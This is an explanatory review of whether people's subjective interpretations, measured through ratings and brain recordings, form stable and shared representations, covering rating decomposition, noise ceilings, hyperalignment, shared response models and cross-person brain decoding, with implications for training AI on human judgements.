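# Can Subjective Interpretation Be Captured as a Stable, Shared Representation for Training AI?

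## What it means for an interpretation to be stable and shared

An interpretation is what a person makes of a stimulus such as a picture, a sound or a sentence. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied how much interpretations differ between people. These differences now matter for AI because developers train systems on large numbers of human judgements, commonly pooling many people's judgements into one dataset. How much information is lost in pooling depends on why people disagree. Some disagreements come from personal readings that the same person would give again next month, while others come from slips of attention that nobody would repeat.

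At a retirement party, a colleague toasts the man who is leaving and says, "We'll hardly notice he's gone." Ana laughs, but Ben finds the joke insulting. The remark may have appeared different to them, because Ana heard warmth in the speaker's voice and Ben heard none. Or they may have heard the same tone but differed over meaning, with Ana taking the line to mean that the man had trained his successors well and Ben taking it to mean that he had never done much work. Or they may agree that it was a dig at a lazy colleague but differ over value, because Ana enjoys that sort of humour and Ben does not.

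The word "interpretation" covers appearance, meaning and value, and a single response often mixes them. If Ben gives the joke 2 out of 7 for funniness, his rating could reflect any of the three. To find out which, a researcher has to ask him separately what tone he heard, what he thinks the speaker meant, and whether he liked the joke.

The difference matters for what an AI system should do. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between meaning and value for written text. It calls an input ambiguous when the reader lacks information needed to settle what it means, and polyphonic when people may validly judge it differently, even if its meaning is plain. In one of its polyphonic examples, "I hate boomers", everyone understands the sentence, but people disagree over whether boomers count as a target of hate speech. More context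 can resolve an ambiguity (Ben might have laughed had he known about the successors), but people can still disagree about a polyphonic sentence when they all have the facts. The scheme has no separate category for appearance, which matters more for colours, sounds and faces than for text. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry that things may appear differently to different people back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experienced the same colour differently.

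### The parts of a response

Suppose that several people rate several jokes, and that each person rates each joke more than once. A standard statistical model splits every rating into five parts:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu + s_j + p_i + (sp)_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *i* stands for the person, *j* for the stimulus and *t* for the occasion. The overall mean, μ, is the average of all the ratings. The stimulus effect, *s*, is how far one joke's ratings lie above or below that average for people in general, so it captures what raters agree on. The person effect, *p*, is how high or low one person's ratings run across all the jokes. The person-by-stimulus interaction, *(sp)*, is the part of a person's response to a particular joke that remains after accounting for the joke's general standing and the person's general tendency. Noise, *e*, is the part of a rating that does not recur when the same person rates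 the same joke again.

The person effect is hard to interpret because a high average may reflect a real difference between people or only a different use of the rating scale (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022, *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*). *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives an example in which one person rates three images 1, 2 and 3, and another rates the same images 5, 6 and 7. Both people rank the images in the same order. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* takes only the interaction as evidence of personal judgement. An interaction appears when Ana prefers joke A to joke B and Ben prefers B to A, a reversal that shifting the scale cannot produce.

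A single round of ratings cannot separate the interaction from noise. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why. The last two columns are alternative outcomes for the second occasion.

| Person and joke | First occasion | Second occasion, if the difference recurs | Second occasion, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, joke A | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Ana, joke B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben, joke A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
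| Ben, joke B | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On the first occasion, the overall mean is 4.5. Joke A's average is half a point above that and joke B's is half a point below. Ana's average rating is also half a point above the mean, and Ben's is half a point below. From these effects alone, we would expect Ana to give joke A a 5.5. She gives it a 7, which leaves a remainder of 1.5 points, and the other three cells are also off by 1.5. Ana's remainder could reflect a lasting taste for joke A or just a good mood. If the second occasion matches the third column, her remainder for joke A is 1 point in the same direction, and a stable interaction becomes the better explanation. If it matches the last column, the remainder is 1.5 points in the opposite direction, so averaging the two occasions leaves no interaction, although the effects of joke and person are unchanged.

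In *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025) leave the interaction between rater and item out of their model because it cannot be estimated when each rater rates each item only once. Any real interaction then becomes part of the error term, so a considered personal reading lowers the measured reliability in the same way carelessness does.

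Asking for the same rating twice can make a response look more or less stable than it is. A person who remembers the first rating may give it again, which makes the response look more stable. A joke is rarely as funny the second time, which makes the response look less stable. The length of the gap also matters. A bad mood can last through an afternoon's session and be gone by the following week, so a response may be stable within a session but unstable across days. *Learning new perceptual skills* therefore uses repetition in a later session to separate lasting differences between people from measurement noise and passing states, such as changes in alertness.

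A response can also recur without being an interpretation. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of decomposition to annotators, the people who label data for AI systems. In their model, each annotator has a personal "true" label for an item, which combines a reading common to the population with a stable personal deviation from it. They separate that deviation from the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies and momentary lapses. In one of their examples, an annotator believes that sarcasm is offensive but regularly fails to notice it. Her labels are consistent and differ from other people's, but they are wrong by her own standard. Two identical ratings from her would not expose the mistake, but asking her to review her earlier labels and say whether she stands by them might do so.

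The term "noise" can mislead, because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use it for nearly all unwanted variation in judgement. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises their scheme. Their "level noise" corresponds to the person effect and their "occasion noise" to noise in the narrow sense, but their "pattern noise" covers the interaction, including its stable part. That usage suits criminal sentencing, where two judges ought to reach the same result, but it suits jokes much less well, because two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being wrong.

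### Sharing a space without sharing a position

In the strictest sense, people share an interpretation when they all respond to the same stimulus in the same way. A developer can then pool their judgements freely. One label per item is enough, extra annotators only help average out noise, and a model trained on one group's judgements should suit another group from the same population.

In a looser sense, people share an interpretation if the relations among their responses are the same. Suppose Ana rates three jokes 7, 3 and 5, and Ben rates them 1, 5 and 3. They disagree about every joke, but both place the first two 4 points apart and the third 2 points from each, because each of Ben's ratings is 8 minus Ana's. A developer who averages their ratings gets 4 for every joke and loses the distances that Ana and Ben agree on.

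This pattern of distances is the representational geometry of a set of responses. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the idea for brain activity. A brain region's response to a stimulus is a point in a space with one dimension for each measured unit, and a matrix lists the distance between the points for every pair of stimuli. Researchers can compare two people's matrices without working out which spot in one brain corresponds to which spot in the other.

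Each person needs a mapping, like "subtract from 8", to bring the responses themselves together. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hyperalignment* that the basic algorithm rotates or reflects each person's brain data until responses to the same stimulus lie as close together as possible across people. This leaves all the distances within one person's data unchanged. If people share a common geometry, a developer can train one model on data from many people, provided that each new person first responds to some known stimuli so the mapping can be fitted. Without that calibration, the model may get the new person's responses backwards, as it would with Ben.

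A sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any two sets of responses coincide, so evidence of a match has to come from stimuli that were not used to fit the mapping. A matching geometry also does not settle Locke's question of whether two people experience colours the same way. If Ben's experience of colour were a consistent rotation of Ana's, every distance between colours would be the same for both of them.

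People may also share the dimensions on which they compare things and differ in how much each dimension counts. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013), in *Examining Similarity Structure*, describe a widely used model of this kind, INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling. It gives the distance between stimuli *i* and *j* for person *s* as

$$d_{ijs} = \sqrt{\sum_a w_{sa}\,(x_{ia} - x_{ja})^2}$$

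where *x* is a stimulus's coordinate on dimension *a*, the same for everybody, and *w* is the weight that the person puts on that dimension. Let the dimensions be absurdity and cruelty. Joke P differs from joke Q by 3 units of absurdity and from joke R by 4 units of cruelty. Ben gives both dimensions a weight of 1, so for him P is closer to Q (a distance of 3) than to R (4). Ana gives cruelty a weight of only 0.25. Her distance from P to R shrinks to 2, and P now resembles R more than Q. No rotation would turn Ben's geometry into Ana's, but the two still have a common space.

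If this model holds, a developer can build one space for everyone and estimate a short list of weights for each person, which takes far less data than building a separate model of each person. Using the shared space without the individual weights is risky. Shinkareva and colleagues note that the group space corresponds to someone who gives every dimension equal importance, and that when people's weights differ widely, it is a compromise that may represent none of them.

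### The noise ceiling

No model can predict the part of a response that does not recur. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that limit. A score means little without the ceiling, because a correlation of 0.5 is poor if the ceiling is 0.9 and excellent if it is 0.55.

How much variance a model can explain depends on whether it predicts the group or each person. Suppose that, once the person effect is removed from a set of ratings, the stimulus accounts for 40% of the variance, a stable interaction between person and stimulus for 30%, and noise for 30%. One person's ratings on two occasions will correlate at about 0.7, and two different people's ratings at about 0.4. A perfect model of the group can explain 40% of the variance in individual ratings, while perfect models of each person can explain 70%. The group model therefore misses 30 of the 70 percentage points,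 or about 43% of the predictable variance.

Researchers estimate both personal and group ceilings. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses each rater's consistency with their own earlier ratings as the upper limit on how far raters could agree with one another, so a gap between consistency and agreement points to personal judgement. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* computes a personal ceiling for brain data by comparing each session with the average of the other sessions. A group ceiling compares different people, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* estimates upper and lower bounds for it. The upper bound comes from the distance matrix that best fits everyone at once, which no model can beat. The lower bound comes from finding the best matrix for all but one person and testing it on the person left out. Even the true group matrix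 would score below 1, because people differ and measurements are noisy.

A personal ceiling is hard to obtain for stories and films. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* notes that hearing a narrative a second time does not engage the same mental processes as hearing it the first time, so it uses the similarity between different listeners as its ceiling. A model can reach that ceiling without capturing anything particular to any one listener.

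### Measurements and training methods

Much of the evidence on interpretation comes from two methods of recording brain activity from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity, locating them to within a few millimetres but timing them only to within seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp to within milliseconds, but locates their source much less precisely. Studies that use both, such as *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, can estimate a noise ceiling for each moment in the EEG and for each brain region in the fMRI.

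An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item as a point in a space, usually with similar items close together. Researchers can derive one from people's similarity judgements or extract one from an AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the embedding lengths of several language models, including 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA.

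Training on human comparisons, the subject of their survey, starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the standard form, the score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who made the choice, so a stable difference between Ana and Ben becomes part of the error.

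### The question in testable form

The question of whether subjective interpretation can serve as a stable, shared representation must be narrowed before it can be tested. Researchers can test which kinds of stimulus and response show a large person-by-stimulus interaction, and whether that interaction recurs when people repeat the ratings. If the interaction is small, one label per item is enough. If it looks large in a single round of ratings but disappears when the ratings are repeated, each item needs more ratings. A developer has reason to model individuals only if the interaction is large and recurs. In that case, it matters whether a personal mapping or a few weights can place those individuals in a common space.

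Albohn and colleagues predict that people will agree more on judgements that rest on visible features, such as how masculine a face looks, than on abstract ones that combine many cues, such as how trustworthy it looks. Even for a single stimulus, stability and agreement may depend on which judgement people are asked to make. Ana and Ben could agree every time about the tone of the toast, change their minds about what the speaker meant, and consistently disagree about whether it was funny.

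## Brain recordings that can be placed in one common space

A rating depends on the question a researcher asks, but researchers can record brain activity without asking one. Ana and Ben can watch the same film in a scanner without judging anything, and a researcher can then look for what their responses have in common. The hard part is matching each piece of Ben's recording to a piece of Ana's, because brains differ in their fine layout even where they do the same job.

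### Comparing the same spot in two brains

The simplest method is intersubject correlation. An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and records one signal from each. Ana and Ben each listen to the same story in the scanner, and the researcher correlates the signal over time in each of Ben's voxels with the signal from the voxel at the same anatomical position in Ana's brain.

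Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, treat Ana's signal in one voxel as a sum of three parts:

$$x_A(t) = \alpha_A\,c(t) + \beta_A\,\mathrm{id}_A(t) + \varepsilon_A(t)$$

Here *c(t)* is the response to the story that all listeners share. The middle term, *id*, is a response that the story triggers only in Ana, perhaps because it reminds her of something or because she feels an emotion later than others do. The last term, ε, covers everything unrelated to the story, such as head movements and thoughts about shopping. Only *c(t)* is the same for Ana and Ben, so the correlation between them grows with its weight, α. In a simulation where the shared part made up half of the signal, pairs of listeners correlated at about 0.5. Correlating each listener with the average of all the others gives about 0.71 for the same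 mixture, because averaging removes most of what is specific to each listener, so values from the two methods are not comparable.

A high correlation means that a region carries information about the story and that its activity follows the story in the same way in different people. It does not show what that information is. The correlation may not even reflect the story's content, since some stimuli lead people to breathe in time with them, and breathing strongly affects the fMRI signal. Researchers narrow down the possibilities by changing the stimulus. In one experiment that Nastase and colleagues describe, Russian speakers heard a story in Russian and English speakers heard a translation. Regions whose activity correlated between the groups were therefore following the content, not the sound of the words.

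A low correlation is harder to interpret because the region may not respond to the story at all, or it may respond strongly but differently in each person. Intersubject correlation cannot distinguish these cases, because *id* and ε both drop out. Playing Ana the story twice and correlating the two recordings would recover the part of *id* that recurs, although people respond less to a story they already know.

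Two brains can also hold the same information in different fine patterns. Suppose that in Ana's brain, the left of two neighbouring voxels is active for faces and the right for houses, and that in Ben's brain the two are reversed. Each pair separates faces from houses perfectly, but both the left voxels and the right voxels correlate at −1 across the two people. Blurring the images, a common remedy for small misalignments, would merge each pair and erase the distinction.

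The problem affects most of the detail in visual activity. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that only the ten or so largest shared dimensions of the response were in matching places in different people's brains. The rest appeared only after the researchers fitted a separate rotation for each person, though more precise anatomical alignment might have revealed some of them.

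### Hyperalignment

Hyperalignment handles the swapped voxels as a problem in geometry. Let *B_A* be a matrix of Ana's data with one row for each moment of a film and one column for each voxel, and let *B_B* be the same for Ben. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection *R* that brings Ana's rows as close as possible to Ben's:

$$R^{*} = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \lVert B_A R - B_B \rVert_F^2$$

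The expression to be minimised is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. The condition $R^{\top}R = I$ rules out stretching or squeezing. The solution takes a single singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that splits $B_A^{\top}B_B$ into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The best rotation is then $R^{*} = UV^{\top}$. For the faces and houses, $R^{*}$ swaps the two columns.

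With more than two people, Haxby and colleagues align each person's data to the average of the people already aligned, then repeat the process to refine the average. Rotating Ana's data doesn't change the distances within it, so her personal responses remain until someone replaces her data with the group average.

Each dimension of the common space is a weighted mixture of voxels, with different weights for each person, so it does not correspond to a place in the brain. However, *R* contains these weights, and its transpose maps a pattern from the common space back into an individual brain. Researchers have used this to predict where a person's face-responsive areas are from other people's scans. In several regions of visual cortex, the predicted maps correlated at more than 0.8 with maps from the person's own scans.

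The whole-cortex version preserves distances only approximately. To avoid mixing signals from distant regions, it fits rotations in many small overlapping patches and adds them together, which moves some information between neighboring patches. In one dataset, this raised the average correlation between people's local geometries from 0.21 to 0.32. A pure rotation within fixed patches could not have changed that correlation, so part of the apparent disagreement between brains had come from comparing patches that did not cover the same functions.

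The original study, by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), derived 35 common dimensions from how ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects, responded to a film. A classifier trained on other people's aligned data could then identify what a person was seeing as accurately as one trained on that person's own data. Across the whole cortex, Haxby and colleagues report an average accuracy of 1.0% for identifying short film segments from other people's responses after anatomical alignment and 13.7% after hyperalignment, a large relative gain from a low baseline.

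How well a fitted rotation transfers depends on the stimuli used to fit it. Rotations fitted to a film also work for still pictures in unrelated experiments, because a film puts the brain into many different states. Those fitted to a narrow set of stimuli may work within that experiment but transfer poorly to others. A developer therefore could not safely calibrate on a handful of jokes to place a new person's responses to jokes in a common space.

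### The shared response model

The shared response model goes further than hyperalignment in separating what people have in common from everything else. *BrainIAK*, a description of a software toolkit for brain imaging, contrasts it with intersubject correlation, which takes for granted that matching places do matching jobs. The model represents the data of person *i* as

$$X_i = W_i S + E_i, \qquad W_i^{\top}W_i = I_k$$

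Here *X_i* has one row for each voxel or electrode and one column for each moment. *S* contains the time courses of *k* shared features and is the same for everybody. *W_i* describes how those features appear in one person's brain, and *E_i* is whatever remains. The researcher chooses a small *k*, and an algorithm estimates *S* and all the *W_i* together.

Unlike a full rotation, this discards most of each person's dimensions. Haxby and colleagues note that the compression distorts the distances between a person's responses but also appears to remove noise. But if Ana dislikes a character and her brain responds the same way each time he appears, that response goes into *E_i* along with her lapses of attention, even though it isn't noise. Projecting her recording onto the shared features keeps any personal deviation that lies along those *k* dimensions and drops the rest, while using *S* in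 place of her recording drops all personal deviation.

*Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment with large language models* (Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues, 2025), from Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton, shows both the benefit of a common space and the difficulty of interpreting that benefit. The researchers recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in eight patients for clinical reasons, while the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They then used linear regression to predict the activity of 184 language-sensitive electrodes from each word's contextual embedding in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. They fitted everything on nine tenths of the story and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had served as the test set.

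Predictions for the original recordings correlated with the real activity at 0.188 on average. After the researchers passed the recordings through a space of five shared features and back again, the correlation was 0.257, a gain of 37%. The variance explained rose from about 3.5% to 6.6%. Compressing the pooled electrodes to five components without aligning the patients gave clearly worse predictions in the compressed space, so compression alone does not explain the benefit of alignment.

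The researchers filtered the test recordings as well as the training recordings, which made the test recordings easier to predict by removing much of the noise and any personal response outside the five features. The 37% gain therefore does not mean that the language model explained 37% more of each brain's original activity. In a separate analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted unfiltered recordings. They left out one patient at a time, fitted that patient's mapping on part of the story, and used the other patients' activity to predict the patient's recordings for a new part. The average correlation was 0.284, with individual patients between 0.216 and 0.368. For one patient with electrodes only in the right hemisphere, predictions based solely on other people's left hemispheres reached 0.305, so the common signal does not depend on matching electrode locations.

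### Testing whether a rotation is the right map

Hyperalignment assumes that brains differ by a rotation, but a stricter or looser relation might fit better. In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2025) compared three possibilities in 19 epilepsy patients who viewed pictures of faces, houses, tools and other categories. The data came from 244 recording contacts, some counted twice because 14 patients saw two of the three picture sets.

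The strictest hypothesis is that each electrode contact in one brain has a counterpart in another that responds to the same pictures. To test it, the researchers searched for the best one-to-one pairing. The relational hypothesis is that only the angles between whole patterns of activity match, so a rotation can map one brain's patterns onto the other's, and individual contacts need not correspond. The loosest hypothesis allows any linear map, including one that stretches the patterns. The researchers compared the three hypotheses on pictures they had held back from the fitting.

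On those pictures, the rotation matched patients to each other much better than the one-to-one pairing did in every category. The general linear map fitted the training pictures best but did worse than the rotation in 9 of 12 tests, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Pairing the contacts at random barely changed the rotation's score. Each contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons around it, and Lipman and colleagues warn against reading the signal as that of individual cells, so these results don't show that single neurons differ between people while their relations agree.

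They also argue that relations between responses are the code underlying perception, because those relations are what different brains share. This argument assumes that people largely see the world alike. That is reasonable for telling a face from a house, but it means the study cannot also be evidence that people see things alike. The study identifies the best match among three candidates, and even the best match can leave much unmatched.

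### Finding the rotation without shared images

The alignments described so far rely on people seeing or hearing the same things, so that the researcher knows which responses belong together. If the geometry of responses is distinctive enough, it should be possible to match them without knowing this, just as one could match an unlabelled map of a country to a labelled one by the pattern of its towns. Researchers have applied this idea to judgements of colour similarity, and Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried it on brain activity in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*.

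The researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people viewed up to 10,000 photographs each, up to three times per photograph, over as many as 40 scanning sessions. Most of the photographs were seen by only one person, and the alignment used only those. The researchers first trained a separate encoder for each person, which turned the activity of about 85,000 voxels into 128 numbers. The encoder gave more weight to voxels that responded consistently when a photograph was repeated. Training moved the numbers for repeated viewings of the same photograph closer together and those for different photographs further apart. This stage used no other person's data and no AI model of images.

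To align two people's responses, the method sorts each person's responses into clusters, then pairs the clusters so that the distances between one person's clusters best match those between the other's. This gives each response in one person a provisional match in the other, and the Procrustes formula calculates a rotation from these matches. The method then repeatedly rotates the responses, pairs nearby ones again and recalculates the rotation. Because a poor start can lead to a poor rotation, the researchers made ten attempts for each pair of people. They kept the set of rotations that were most consistent with one another, so that mapping one person's responses to a second person and then to a third gave nearly the same result as mapping them directly to the third.

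The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in the alignment. The researchers took one person's response to a photograph, averaged over three viewings, rotated it into another person's space, and ranked the second person's 515 responses by their closeness to it. The right photograph came first 78% of the time, against 0.2% by chance, and its average rank was 2.7. Replacing the rotations for each pair with one rotation per person into a common space raised the success rate to 82%. Rotations fitted with up to 485 additional photographs that both people had seen reached 88%.

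| Comparison | Right photograph ranked first | Correlation of geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, compressed voxel data, no alignment | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| Two people, rotation from geometry alone | 78% | 0.63 |
| Two people, rotation from shared photographs | 88% | 0.63 |
| Two people, both mapped into an AI image model's space | 48% | 0.73 |
| Two people, both mapped into an AI sentence model's space | 35% | 0.76 |
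| One person, two single viewings | 82% | 0.53 |

Much of the matching accuracy comes from the encoder. Another matching method, which pairs responses by their distances without fitting a rotation, found the right photograph 1% of the time with compressed voxel data and 47% of the time with the encoder's output. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that using the same encoder design and training objective for everyone may have made the spaces more alike, and that they have not separated this effect from similarity between the brains.

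A further test used the common space to predict activity in individual voxels of a person's brain. Predictions from another person's responses correlated with the real activity at 0.350, about four fifths of the 0.431 correlation for predictions from the person's own responses.

### Why identification can succeed when the geometries differ

The correlation of 0.63 is the same for both kinds of rotation because rotations don't change distances, so no better rotation could raise it. Two people's geometries correlate more strongly (0.63) than one person's geometries from two viewings (0.53) because the comparison between people averages three viewings for each person, which removes much of the noise, while the comparison within a person uses single viewings.

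Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of an average from the reliability of single measurements. It gives only a rough correction here, because it was not designed for distances between brain responses. For three viewings, the result is 3 × 0.53 / (1 + 2 × 0.53), or about 0.77. If the noise ceiling is near that value, noise does not fully explain the shortfall at 0.63, and the two people's geometries differ somewhat.

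Identification can work well despite such differences because it requires only that the right photograph be closer than the wrong ones. Suppose that Ana and Ben see photographs of a teddy bear, a dog and a wolf, and that their aligned responses fall at these points on a line:

| | Teddy bear | Dog | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Ana's response to the dog photograph is 2 units from Ben's, 4 from his response to the teddy bear and 5 from his response to the wolf, so the two dog responses are matched. All three photographs are matched correctly in both directions. But the dog is closer to the teddy bear for Ana and closer to the wolf for Ben, who might have been bitten as a child. Ana's three distances between photographs correlate with Ben's at 0.65, close to the figure in the real data. With 128 dimensions, perfect identification can coexist with such differences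 even more easily, because unrelated photographs differ in many directions at once, and a modest personal shift will seldom move a response closer to the wrong one.

In the real results, the two measures also diverge in the opposite direction. Mapping everyone's responses into a sentence model's space produced the highest correlation of geometries but a much lower rate of identification, probably because one caption fits many photographs. A space built on captions can group photographs of surfers together and photographs of kitchens together for everybody, and still confuse one kitchen with another.

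### What a decoder needs from a new person

A decoder is a model that uses brain activity to infer what a person is seeing or hearing. Even with a common space, nearly all decoders need some data from each new person. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) notes that anatomical alignment is not enough for decoding meaning, and fits a separate linear layer for each brain.

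Decoders now need much less data from each new person. According to *VoxelFormer* (2025), a decoder called MindEye2, trained on about 250 hours of scans from seven people, can adapt to an eighth with one hour of data. Its image reconstructions are then comparable to those of an earlier model trained on 40 hours from a single person. *Efficient Multi Subject Visual Reconstruction from fMRI Using Aligned Representations* (Zangos, Ebadulla and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first trains a small adapter to align the new person's responses to shared photographs with those of a reference person. Choosing the most informative photographs cut the number needed from 250 to 150. The method has an advantage when data are limited, but with all 40 hours it performed about as well as ordinary training. Nearly perfect alignment in the common space did not by itself lead to better reconstructions.

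Calibrating on shared photographs leaves most of a large dataset unused when people mostly saw different ones. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) uses an artificial neural network as a scaffold so that each person's unshared images can contribute too. The shared response model and Procrustes alignment had only 872 common images to work with. However, *Duala* (2026) warns that alignment without shared stimuli can blur the boundaries between image categories for new people. According to *StableMind* (2026), earlier decoders had not properly addressed how to adapt to small amounts of new data.

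Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) built the broadest system so far. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, they trained a single decoder on eight datasets with 93 participant entries and about 163,000 different stimuli. In versions without information about participants' identities, adding more source data improved accuracy on a held-out dataset by up to 92% over the starting point. The decoder's common space comes from CLIP, an AI model trained to match images with captions. Its success therefore shows that recordings from many brains can be mapped into an existing space, which is weaker than showing that the brains' own geometries agree.

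### From the same image to the same meaning

These results come from a small number of people. The work of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, the adapter of Zangos and colleagues, MindEye2 and the comparison with 872 shared images all use recordings from the same eight volunteers, and some use only the four who completed every session. Their findings agree partly because they come from the same people. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) also aligns recordings across people without cross-person supervision, but it tests cross-person decoding only on the 12 ordered pairs that four people form.

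More photographs do not make up for having few volunteers. The 95% interval around Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' 82% success rate was 81% to 84% when they resampled the photographs, but 73% to 91% when they left out one person at a time. Volunteers who lie still through dozens of scanning sessions are also unusual, and the method needs repeated viewings to separate the signal from the noise. We don't know whether it would work with an hour of ordinary scans.

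The experiments also used a narrow range of content. People agree on much of what everyday photographs and a podcast story contain. Ana and Ben, for example, would both recognize a kitchen. None of these experiments tested whether an insult, a joke or a painting maps to the same place in the common space for two people who interpret it differently.

Even photographs can be identified from brain activity without a shared meaning. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried their encoder on primary visual cortex alone, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which responds mainly to local features such as edges. From that area, they could match a person's responses to two viewings of the same photograph 54% of the time, choosing among 515 photographs. The test compared people only with themselves, but it shows how much identification is possible from the look of an image. Accuracy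 was 82% with the full set of visual regions, and some of the difference may come from what the image depicts.

Language provides better evidence for shared meaning. The correlations between Russian and English listeners cannot come from the sounds of the words. In the podcast study, embeddings that reflect each word's context predicted the shared features better than phonetic or grammatical descriptions. Both results concern what happens in a story, but listeners who follow the same events can still disagree about whether a character is kind or an ending is sad.

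Lipman and colleagues expect the relational codes for colour in a totally colour-blind person to show no correlation with those of someone who sees colours normally, a prediction that would help test how much a match reveals. Yet if both people looked at the same photographs of fruit, a decoder could probably still pair up their responses from the shapes alone.

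## Brain recordings that differ reliably from person to person

After researchers align two people's brain recordings, some differences remain, and the photograph study by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues showed that noise probably does not fully explain them. These differences are personal only if they reappear when researchers scan the same person again, and even then they may have nothing to do with interpretation. Ana's recordings might differ from Ben's in every scan because her cortex folds differently, scanners make her sleepy, she looks at other parts of the picture, or the picture means something else to her.

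### Recurrence over days and weeks

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two days while they looked at pictures of objects. Each participant saw photos from their own life and unfamiliar ones, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do you see what I see* (2014). Each person's representational geometry for the objects was stable across both days and distinctive to that person, both in early visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex, a later visual region involved in recognising objects.

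Participants also judged how dissimilar the objects were. The geometry in inferior temporal cortex predicted these judgements, and for personally meaningful objects it also predicted the part of a person's judgements that was unique to them. Ana might group her grandmother's teapot with her grandmother's armchair, while a stranger would group it with other crockery.

In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, Colón and Rogers (2026) scanned people twice, several weeks apart. They trained decoders to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face, a place or an object, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Decoders trained and tested within the second session were 66.9% accurate. Those trained on a person's first session and tested on the same person's second were 65.5% accurate, so the gap between sessions barely reduced accuracy. Decoders trained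 on other people were only 42.2% accurate.

We can infer little from that gap of 23 percentage points about the differences between people that remain after functional alignment, because Colón and Rogers matched voxels by their position in the brain. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in fine-scale layout, which hyperalignment could have reduced.

*Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints* tested stability over a much longer interval using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. The study mapped the frequencies at which different parts of each person's brain tend to oscillate. These maps identified people with over 95% accuracy when both maps came from halves of one recording, and with 74% accuracy when they came from separate recordings. They remained stable in recordings more than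 four years apart. The lower accuracy across recordings suggests that studies that test stability within a single session may overestimate it.

### Differences across a hundred dimensions

*High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (2025) looks for personal differences that remain after alignment. Han and Bonner analysed existing fMRI recordings from 42 of 43 people, who had each watched four films of about 7 to 12 minutes each. Three films showed social interactions and one showed purely mechanical actions.

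Their method, cross-decomposition, compares two people at a time. For Ana and Ben, it takes the recordings from three films, with one row per moment and one column per voxel, and factorises the covariance between her voxels and his:

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}) = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of *U* is a pattern across Ana's voxels, and the corresponding column of *V* is the pattern across Ben's voxels that rises and falls with it. Procrustes alignment uses the same factorisation, but cross-decomposition also ranks the paired patterns by how strongly they covary. It then applies them to the fourth film:

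$$\Sigma_{\text{test}} = \mathrm{cov}(X_{\text{test}}U,\; Y_{\text{test}}V)$$

The diagonal of this matrix shows how much Ana and Ben share on each dimension during a film not used in the fitting. The amount fell smoothly from one dimension to the next and stayed above the level in time-shuffled data for about 150 dimensions.

Some pairs of people share more than others. Han and Bonner put the values for all 861 pairs into a matrix for each range of dimensions. Suppose Ana and Ben share a lot on dimensions 11 to 20, but neither shares much with Cleo. If the same pattern appears in films with different plots, it probably reflects something lasting about the three people. Matrices from the odd-numbered films correlated with those from the even-numbered films in all four brain regions tested, in every range out to more than a hundred dimensions. The correlations remained after controlling for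 head movement and ordinary intersubject correlation. Matrices from the same range also matched better than matrices from different ranges, so two people with similar broad patterns of activity may still differ in the fine ones.

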